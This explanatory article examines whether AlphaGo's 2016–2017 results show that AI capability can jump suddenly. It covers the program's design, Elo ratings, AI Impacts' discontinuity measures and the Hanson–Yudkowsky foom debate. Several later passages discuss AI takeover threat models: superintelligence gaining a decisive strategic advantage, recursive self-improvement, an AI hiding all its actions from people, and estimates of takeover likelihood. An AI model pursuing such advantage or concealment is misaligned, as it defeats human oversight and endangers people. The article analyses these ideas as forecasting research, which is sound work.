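# AlphaGo's 2016 victory as evidence in the debate over discontinuous AI progress

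## AlphaGo, its matches and the dispute about sudden AI progress

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Until October 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap.

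Researchers who study the long-term course of AI had argued for years over whether machine capability would grow steadily or jump, and the match gave them a concrete case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, took it as a sign that capability can jump. George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others disagreed. They replied that skill at one game is too narrow to be much evidence about AI in general, or that the result was due to DeepMind's hardware and staff and the little effort anyone had put into Go before.

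### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture opposing stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. In principle, a computer can solve such a game by following every line of play to the end, assuming that each side always picks its best option, and working backwards to the present move. Computers have solved checkers and noughts and crosses.

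Go is far too large to search exhaustively. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, counts about 250 possible moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, which gives 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, lines of play. Many of those lines pass through the same positions, so the number of distinct positions is smaller. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts it at 10¹⁷⁰. That is still far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

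Chess is also too large to solve, at around 10¹²⁰ by the same kind of count, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position they have reached. Deep Blue scored 200 million positions a second. Nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for Go. Players speak of "light" and "heavy" shapes and of *aji*, the latent possibilities in a group of stones, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* points out that such ideas are much harder to put into code than the rules of the game. Dean calls scale the only technical problem with Go. The two accounts fit together, since a program that cannot judge a half-finished game has to search to the end of it, and Go's game tree is too large for that.

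From 2006 the strong programs worked around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays the rest of the game many times, using quick, rather weak moves, and counts how often the move leads to a win. It then spends more time on the moves that win more often. This method brought programs to the level of good amateurs.

### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of internal numbers that are adjusted during training until the outputs are useful. According to Silver and Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo*, the policy network predicts good moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 options, and the value network estimates who is winning, so the search need not run to the end of the game. Both networks process the board much as image-recognition software processes a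 small picture.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. But it still played poorly without search, winning only 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program built on Monte Carlo tree search.

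In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had chosen more probable after a win and less probable after a loss, which is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. After more than a million games, the new network, still without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi.

The value network needed a different kind of data. Ideally it would estimate the chance of winning from a position against perfect play, but no records of such games exist, so DeepMind trained it to estimate the chance that the self-play network would win from that position when playing itself. The self-play network played another 30 million games. DeepMind took one position from each and fitted the value network to predict the final result, minimizing the squared error.

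During a match, the search combines these parts. In each pass, AlphaGo follows a line of play from the current board, preferring moves that the policy network rates as likely, that have done well in earlier passes, or that it has hardly explored. When it reaches a new position, it takes the value network's estimate, and for some positions it also plays the game to its end with a fast, crude policy to get a second estimate. It uses the result to update its score for every move along that line. After many passes, AlphaGo plays the move that has done best.

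Dean notes that AlphaGo's search used the imitation network to suggest moves, although the self-play network was a much stronger player. Self-play therefore influenced AlphaGo's match play through the value network.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs, and it beat them even after giving them four free moves. Yet Dean describes it as an assembly of fairly standard methods at very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering, and Scientific American found no genuinely new insight in its algorithms. This matters to the dispute because where to expect the next leap depends on whether leaps come from new ideas or from large, well-organised efforts.

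### Dan ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Go players are traditionally ranked in kyu and dan. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then move up through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, and a 2-dan professional is far stronger than a 2-dan amateur.

Players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones, which the weaker player places before play begins. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, so a 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, and a 1-dan and a 9-dan professional are usually no more than two or three stones apart. Because 9 dan is the highest rank, the best players in the world share it with others who are clearly weaker. Handicaps can also be used to roughly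 measure the strength of programs. The program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with the same handicap in 2013.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, measure strength from results alone. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score, meaning the share of games that player should win when draws are impossible, is

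E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the gap is 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and 1 divided by 1.27 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should win 79% of the games. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91%, and a gap of 800 points means about 99%. After a set of games, the system changes each rating by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. A player who was expected to win 7.9 games out of ten and won nine gains 1.1 × K points.

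In this system, only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by a chain of games. Go organisations also use their own variants. A 100-point lead gives a 64% expected score under the standard formula, but about 71% between a 1-kyu and a 2-kyu player on the European Go Federation's scale. Comparing ratings from different lists is therefore of little use. Ratings are also imprecise at the extremes. If one side wins every game, the results show that the gap is large but not how large.

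### The matches

| Date | Version | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, European champion, 2-dan professional | 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
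| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

AlphaGo played Fan Hui privately in DeepMind's London office, and DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it announced the match together with a paper in *Nature*. Fan was a professional but ranked outside the world's top 300, so his defeat did not show how AlphaGo would fare against the best players.

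Lee Sedol lost the first three games in Seoul. The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers found that the imitation network had given a human player about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before answering. In the fourth game, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played move 78, which its networks had not rated as likely. AlphaGo then played badly and resigned at move 180. In June 2016, Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, said they had fixed the weakness. AlphaGo won the fifth game.

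Five games are a small sample. A player with a lead of about 240 Elo points would win 4–1 on average, but if the players were exactly equal, AlphaGo would still do at least that well about 19% of the time. Later games settled whether AlphaGo was stronger than the best human players. Around the New Year, an account eventually named "Master" won 60 games in a row on the Tygem and FoxGo servers, against opponents who included many world champions, and DeepMind then confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. All but one of these were fast games, with 20 or 30 seconds a move, which could have favoured the machine. The match against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, removed that doubt because its games were full-length. Ke lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but that margin is a poor guide to the difference in strength. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning regardless of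 the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two points over an 85% chance of winning by 50.

At Wuzhen, DeepMind also reported the gaps between AlphaGo versions in handicap stones. AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. These figures come from games between AlphaGo versions and do not convert directly into handicaps against humans. DeepMind then retired the program from competition.

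That October, Silver and Hassabis (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random play and knew only the rules. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks and took only the positions of the stones as input, and the search no longer played games out to the end. In each round of training, the network and the search together played games, the network learned to predict the moves and winners of those games, and the improved network made the search stronger for the next round. Each round brought a small improvement, and after three days AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

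### What counts as a discontinuity

Whether these results amount to a sudden jump depends on what one would otherwise have expected. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has developed the most explicit test. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what past trends would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of at least 100 years is "large". A discontinuity is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

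Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once shows no discontinuity.

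Choosing the trend takes judgement. In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts asks for at least two earlier data points, normally treats the trend as linear or exponential, and averages the rate over whatever stretch of the past seems relevant. After two unusually fast steps in a row, the researchers treat the faster pace as the new trend, so a third step of the same size no longer stands out. The result also depends on what is measured. A new cotton gin might transform the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day but hardly change the cost of clean cotton. In Go, one can track the best rating any program has reached, or the best rating for a given amount of computing power. AI Impacts meant the second when it named recent Go programs, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to check, in a list of research projects quoted in *Discontinuous progress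 in technological trends*. A resource-adjusted trend is the progress one would expect after allowing for changes in data and staff as well as hardware.

Large jumps do occur. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found discontinuities of ten years or more in 20 of them. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so they treat that share as a loose upper bound. In computer chess, a useful comparison for Go, the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018.

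### The foom debate

AlphaGo revived an older argument about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long exchange of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, which Yudkowsky called "foom". The posts form the core of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also includes a transcript of an in-person debate from 2011.

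Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and took Douglas Engelbart as his test case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. That was about as good a start as UberTool could hope for, but the team didn't take over any industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Someone who expects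 a small team of AI minds to take over the world therefore needs to explain why the AI would succeed where UberTool would not.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the system that makes the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, together with the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains had come to dominate the planet and Engelbart had not.

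Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices (Hanson's "lumpy" design) and when earlier wins bring in more resources. It shrinks when rivals can learn from each other's work, share standards, or depend on one another for supplies. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. They disagreed about how AI would score on it. Hanson saw no reason to think that AI projects would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. He also believed that information had come to leak more easily over history, so that farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions did. Go is only a game, but AlphaGo supplied evidence on two items on the list: how much a few design choices can matter,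 and how far one team can get ahead.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how the debate has since moved from whether progress will be fast or slow to whether it will be continuous. In Christiano's version of continuity, incredibly powerful AI will arrive after merely very powerful AI has already changed the economy a great deal. Continuous progress can also be fast. If each step of an AI's self-improvement were only slightly larger than the last, no single step would break the trend, but the AI could still improve too quickly for anyone to respond.

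### Why a sudden jump would matter

Much of the interest in whether AI progress will be sudden comes from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or actor to dominate all others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that such an advantage probably requires a large discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, the case for preparing for such an advantage is only as strong as the case for expecting a discontinuity.

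When progress is steady, a project six months ahead of its competitors has only six months' worth of extra progress, so everybody else has something nearly as good. This is true even when copying is easy. When a better audio player appears, millions of machines can run it the next day, but each of them was already running a slightly worse one. A project that suddenly has 50 years' worth of extra progress has no such close rivals. How long it keeps that lead depends on how quickly others can copy it, and therefore on the leaks Hanson describes.

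AI Impacts did not find the arguments for a large discontinuity near AGI convincing, but it considered the question open and named evidence that would raise its estimate, such as a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been working to improve. It cautioned that a single case among many areas of AI research would not change the probability very much or show where to expect the next one. Go meets the condition about earlier work because programmers had been writing Go programs since the 1960s, although the opposing camps disagree about how hard anyone had tried. Whether AlphaGo was a substantial discontinuity depends on how far it stood above the trend set by those programs.

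## The case that AlphaGo showed how suddenly capability can jump

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a warning before it had played Lee Sedol. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, he wrote a Facebook post about signs that little time might remain before advanced AI. He wrote that non-professionals take alarm too easily, but he counted AlphaGo as one of these signs, unlike Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or self-driving cars.

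### January 2016: why AlphaGo and not Deep Blue

Yudkowsky treated the two victories differently because the programs worked differently. Chess-style search fails at Go, and human masters learn the game largely by intuition. He attributed this ability to the learning procedure of the human cortex, which generalises well to tasks it did not evolve for. If an artificial neural network could pick up the same kind of intuition, researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalise as the cortex does. He saw another real sign of this in an earlier result, in which a single network design had learned to play many old computer games. He did not think that deep learning in particular would lead all the way to AGI, but he concluded that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing methods already touch on its foundations.

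In the post, Yudkowsky also took AlphaGo to be at least a decade ahead of trend, and therefore a counterexample to the idea that new algorithms never push capability off a smooth exponential curve. He credited the figure to DeepMind's paper, but the paper said that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, which describes expectations and doesn't measure past progress. He added that he had earlier named sharply above-trend Go play by a neural algorithm as a warning sign, though only in private conversation. He suggested that the next sign would be a similar jump in programming, still short of human level but including things that people had thought impossibly difficult for AI.

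Objections came quickly on LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers discuss AI. In the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), one commenter wrote that the argument "proves too much". When programs beat the best checkers and chess players, people could have said that searching large spaces of combinations was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. They could have said much the same when Monte Carlo programs reached amateur dan level at Go, since professionals and amateurs use the same cortical algorithm. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that has moved from recognising images to playing Go should soon extend to other tasks. The objector replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry to run a spreadsheet and a video game.

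The comparison with checkers and chess is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, who had excluded Deep Blue because its techniques do not carry over to other tasks. But the objector did identify a step that Yudkowsky had not defended. A network can match human intuition at Go without acquiring it the way humans do, and the objector listed human abilities that the networks of 2016 lacked, such as learning from a single example.

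### March 2016: a post overtaken by the fourth game

Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after the second game against Lee and posted it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third. Much of it explains why observers could not see how strong the program was. Some professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well until the play turned against him, but Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. Because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, a position could look even to a human while Lee's chances steadily shrank. For all anyone knew, he wrote, AlphaGo could have given Lee a one-stone handicap and still won. He argued that anyone who thought they saw AlphaGo make a mistake should conclude that they had misjudged the move, just as someone who sees an obvious pattern in share prices should doubt their own judgement.

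Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with moves that really were bad. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, republished Yudkowsky's post on 15 March, he added a note saying that this loss had at least partially invalidated the post. He still doubted that AlphaGo was only slightly better than Lee and thought it was more likely "superhuman with bugs". But he allowed that the Kasparov Window might be wider than he had thought. This was his term for the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. A wide window would give people more time to learn from such machines.

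The post's argument about the pace of progress does not depend on flawless play. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that going from one person on Mars to overpopulation had taken only five months, the time between the Fan and Lee matches. He thought more general AI might follow the same course. An algorithm gives an exciting result, a company adds many researchers and a lot of computing power, and a few months later the result is far more dramatic. In this account, the jumps get bigger as the world's stock of hardware grows, because each new insight can run on more machines. Money and hardware are therefore part of how a jump happens, so evidence that DeepMind spent heavily would refute the claim that insight alone explains AlphaGo, but not the claim that such jumps occur.

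Yudkowsky also thought that AlphaGo had vindicated his view that one project can get far ahead of others. Hanson expected AI companies to depend on one another for specialised parts. When Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that no AI companies were trading such parts, Hanson replied that AI was still terrible and that they would start trading as it improved. AI had improved by 2016, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had worked with none of the firms that sold Go programs and had used very few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It adopted Monte Carlo tree search, trained on a large database of human games, and built most of the rest itself. Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind had stayed ahead even after publishing the method behind the October version. But rivals had then had the method for only about seven weeks, which was hardly long enough to find out whether they could use it.

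Yudkowsky's last point about pace was that human ability occupies a narrow band on the scale of possible ability. During the first game he tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won by three games instead of four or five (evidently meaning that the winner would take only three of the five games). DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and a program improving that fast was unlikely to be level with Lee on the day. The 4–1 score was consistent with his view, but a fairly modest lead in strength would also explain it. DeepMind could also measure its program's progress and choose when to issue the challenge, so the date was not random. Yudkowsky wrote that there had been a time when AI was roughly as good as the best human players, "and it was a week in late January". That was a guess, since the only public evidence on how AlphaGo compared with humans came from the October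 and March matches.

### October 2017: three inferences from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a cleaner example because it used no human games and had a simpler design. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he called it "an element of evidence" for his side of the argument with Hanson. His case consists of three inferences with different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

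One inference is that accumulated human knowledge is a weaker barrier to rapid AI progress than Hanson believed. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson held that AI cannot advance quickly in many fields at once because each field requires a great deal of specialised knowledge, which a better overall design (Hanson's word was "architecture") cannot replace. Go players have built up such knowledge over centuries, working out opening patterns and tactics that experts teach to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and became stronger than every earlier version, so the barrier is low if Go knowledge is typical.

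AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can do without human games, but not that dropping them made the program stronger, because DeepMind improved the network design at the same time. The weaker premise is that Go is typical. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but pointed out that humans still needed centuries to learn it. He thought a defender of Hanson would instead have to say that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker cannot work out, that humans have collected these facts over centuries, and that AI cannot absorb them quickly from humans, although human students do. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

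The last part of that assumption is hard to defend, since a machine can read what people have written down. The first part is more plausible. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules determined exactly what each move would do and who had won. A medical researcher has no such rules and must wait to see how patients respond.

Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson's view implied no single lab should pull far ahead, because adapting AI to any new field would take many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero needed few components, and one lab had built it. If nobody else could do the same, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either that Google had Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own chips for neural networks, which were not generally available, or that DeepMind had unusual expertise in making existing ideas work, or both. Other rich companies can buy or build comparable chips,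 and expertise can leave with the staff. Neither explanation involves a secret insight, so this version of the argument gives DeepMind less credit for originality than the March 2016 post, which said the company had a "big insight".

The remaining inference is that AI progress with recursive self-improvement should be at least as fast as Go's progress was without it. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom in the debate with Hanson had relied on recursive self-improvement, which Go programs did not do. Human engineers improved and simplified the design, and in two years Go went from a game in which, as Yudkowsky put it, no program had come close to beating a professional to one in which DeepMind no longer bothered to compete.

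This argument holds only if the better design accounts for most of the two years' progress and the starting point was as low as Yudkowsky says. Earlier four-stone handicap wins by Zen and Crazy Stone suggest that programs were some way behind professionals, but not hopelessly far. Self-improvement also played some part, since self-play is a limited form of what Yudkowsky called recursivity. But AlphaGo never changed its own learning method, the kind of change that was central to his 2008 argument.

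Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo is not a general AI and lacks whatever makes humans so much more versatile. He argued that if AI progress were going to be slow, specific to each field and dependent on a large market even after machines gained that versatility, then progress before then should not have looked like AlphaGo.

### The lost bet

Yudkowsky admits at the end of the essay that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because reality was more extreme than his own position on the spectrum between himself and Hanson.

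So AlphaGo was not a successful prediction of his theory. He had long believed in sudden jumps, but he still did not expect this one when money was at stake. This does not contradict the January 2016 post, since one can say in advance that an event would be alarming without expecting it soon. But it does suggest that his view was little help in predicting when or where a jump would come.

AlphaGo can still be evidence for Yudkowsky's view even though he lost the bet, because the strength of the evidence depends on how probable each side's view made the result. Suppose such rapid progress had a 5% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 1% chance on Hanson's. Yudkowsky would have been right to bet against it at even odds, and the result would still favour his view over Hanson's by five to one. If it had a 5% chance on both views, the result would favour neither. The bet is evidence only of Yudkowsky's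 probability, not Hanson's. Hanson replied that a jump in one narrow skill is compatible with his view, which amounts to saying that his probability was not especially low.

Yudkowsky's talk of a spectrum also assumes that the surprise concerned what the two men disagreed about. Someone might equally have lost the bet by underestimating how much effort Google would put into a board game, and that mistake would be little evidence of how suddenly AI improves for a given effort.

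### Old components and a new level of play

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to attack a different argument for gradual progress. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" had based its case for continuity on the idea that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky typed out his objections as he read the essay on 14 September 2021, and a conversation with Christiano followed.

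He objected that an earlier AI can have 19 of the 20 key insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence. He gave AlphaGo as an example, arguing that very little in it was new if one counts everything that went into it, including the multiplication of tensors (arrays of numbers), ReLUs (simple functions that turn negative numbers into zero) and training on TPUs. Yet it broke the trend in Go. Many earlier technologies led up to AlphaGo step by step, but they would not be "smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

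The passage also appears on its own, for example on Issawiki's page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, as Yudkowsky's case for reading AlphaGo that way. In the original, it was one of three objections to one step in Christiano's reasoning. The others were that small differences in ability can have very different consequences, as when an AI can hide all of its actions instead of 95% of them, and that humans have no experience of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's general point was that a technology can develop in small steps while its abilities, or its effects on the world, change abruptly. As an example, he wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one in Chicago by only about an hour.

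If AlphaGo did break the trend, it shows that similar components do not guarantee similar performance, though one case cannot show how often they fail to. But Christiano expected smooth progress on whatever measure people are working hard to improve, and did not rely on a count of components. He explained the large gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution was not selecting either for usefulness. Go would be a clear counterexample to his view only if people had been working hard on it. Six days later, Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky still seemed to be overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked whether neural value networks had produced a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

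This argument is in some tension with the one Yudkowsky made in March 2016, when he said a big insight had carried DeepMind past its competitors. He later said AlphaGo contained only "a very small amount of innovation". The two claims are consistent if a small addition had a large effect. But a small addition is usually easier to copy, so the more his argument relies on shared components, the less reason there is to expect the leader to stay far ahead.

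Issawiki raises the further question of whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind. If the researchers tried and rejected many designs, and the second-best one was nearly as good as AlphaGo, then progress may have been fairly smooth within the company and looked sudden only to outsiders, who saw the finished program. The handicap gaps that DeepMind reported between versions show large improvements after October 2015, but they don't show how quickly the program first reached Fan Hui's level.

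### 2025: "As soon as AI can do X at all"

*The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, would probably cause human extinction. It says AI went "in the span of a year" from never winning a match against the worst Go professionals to never losing one against the best. It later claims more generally that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human at it. The essay applies this to science and engineering and concludes that a superintelligence would very quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

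The claim about Go is defensible as worded. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee but won the match. In the comments under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the generalisation. He thought it was false for chess, recognising dogs in pictures and several other tasks. He thought it was false even for Go, unless "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals.

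A commenter who defended the essay's underlying point agreed that its wording was hyperbolic. Go programs took about eight years to become vastly superhuman, counting from the Monte Carlo programs of 2009, and chess programs took about 40 years, counting from the first ones of roughly human strength in the mid-1960s. But the commenter argued that, for many practical purposes, a machine is useless below some minimum standard. Once a program can recognise dogs about as accurately as a careful human, it is immediately the better choice, because it is faster and cheaper and never gets tired. Arguably, Go programs likewise went instantly from being poor training opponents to being far better ones than any human.

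Another commenter, who knew people who trained with Go programs, said that this was still untrue. The commenter said that Zen had reached 5-dan amateur level in 2011, when some players already trained with it, and that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing for professional qualification. (The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives Zen's rank on the KGS server as 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, so the commenter's date is at most a year early.) Lee still expected to beat AlphaGo after the Fan match, and the commenter thought Lee probably would have won in October 2015. The commenter added that stronger commercial incentives would have produced strong programs earlier and probably spread the progress over a longer period.

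A reader then asked whether this was compatible with a well-known summary in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI. Alexander wrote that Go programs went "from never won a professional game" to "overwhelming world champion" in six months. The Go-playing commenter agreed that the summary was accurate but said it made progress look more discontinuous than it was, because it left out 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as strong as the best amateurs.

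Alexander's full passage skips from 1997, when the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap, to September 2015, when no program had beaten a professional on even terms. Counting wins against professionals doesn't show any progress made in between, because the count stays at zero whether programs are hopeless or nearly good enough. The professional ranks span only a small part of the range in skill from Handtalk to Lee, though crossing them in about half a year is still quick.

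Alexander used Go to illustrate a "moderate" takeoff, not the fastest kind. He added 50 years to each date, so that AI is less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. His reasons for a takeoff lasting days or weeks were faster computers and self-improvement.

In the discussion under MIRI's essay, commenters turned to whether a few years more or less would matter. The defender proposed a softer claim, that once AI is at all competitive with professionals at a task, humans usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, replied that this would substantially complicate the argument. If AI of roughly human ability exists for several years before superintelligence, people will see more clearly what is coming, and they can study those systems and use them for safety research. He thought a three-year window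 made an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another reply argued that gradual progress does not remove the central danger. On that view, the case for expecting catastrophe does not depend on Go having been sudden. The reply compared the situation to a city raising a dragon. The city has to be right about how to control the dragon when it first becomes strong enough to burn the city down, whether it took a day or a decade to grow.

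## Hanson's case that a jump in one narrow skill says little about general AI

Hanson was willing to suppose that AlphaGo was a large advance by a small team, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what such an advance implies for software that has to do nearly everything people do. In March 2016 he published *How Different AGI Software?* on his blog to answer Yudkowsky's claim that progress in Go had confirmed his own predictions from the foom debate. He replied to the AlphaGo Zero essay on 22 October 2017, the day after Yudkowsky reposted it on LessWrong.

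In the October reply, Hanson repeated that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. But he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

### March 2016: products, nations and general AI

Hanson began with ordinary firms, where a small team can often improve a product in secret and share little with its rivals. The team's innovations are "lumpy", meaning that the gain for a given effort varies widely. Occasionally a single innovation adds a lot to the product's value, but most of the total value comes from many small improvements. People find most of these through detailed practice, with only a little help from abstract theory. Innovations also differ in how widely they apply. A better washing machine, for example, washes many kinds of clothes.

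Nations grow much more steadily than firms, because a nation's output combines the work of many teams and no single innovation matters much to the total. Nations also depend more on sharing innovations, and a large nation that stopped exchanging them with others would hurt itself badly, whereas a firm can do well with a secretive team.

Hanson saw the same pattern in software. An operating system full of tools takes a much larger team to write than a typical program, and any one innovation makes less difference to its overall performance. He defined AGI as software with near-human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy, which makes its scope more like a nation's than a product's. A Go program has the narrow scope of an ordinary product, where an occasional large advance is normal. If AGI follows the usual pattern, many teams in many firms will build it, with a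 lot of sharing, and none will get very far ahead.

Hanson wrote that expecting foom requires believing that the software behind AGI will break this pattern. Small teams that share little would have to find unusually large and general innovations, perhaps because AGI depends more on mathematics and basic theory than other software does. He gave this some chance but thought it had received too much attention.

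Narrow programs also improve through both large and small steps. A commenter on Hanson's post described a paper on the winning program in Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Two changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were smaller. The two largest supplied about 40% of the gain, which fits Hanson's claim that small steps add up to most of the value. However, the margin is not wide, and this is only one program.

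Hanson still held this view of AlphaGo three years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he called it "a lump" that looked unusual to anyone who expected every team to progress equally at all times, but not to anyone who looked at the last 70 years of computing. He gave no measurements of earlier lumps to support the comparison.

### The same lump on two scales

An example shows why the breadth of a measure matters. Suppose a system performs 100 equally important tasks, scores 100 points on each, and has been gaining an average of two points a year on each. A new method then adds 100 points to its score on one task. On that task, the gain equals 50 years of progress at the old rate, which AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. The average over all the tasks rises from 100 to 101, which is half a year's progress and too little to notice as a break in the trend.

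The same thing happens over time. Suppose the score on each task has an independent 2% chance each year of rising 100 points and otherwise stays the same. Someone who follows a single task will typically see no change for decades and then a huge jump. The average over 100 tasks rises two points in a typical year and no more than four in about 95% of years. Both measures rise at the same long-run rate, through the same kind of innovations.

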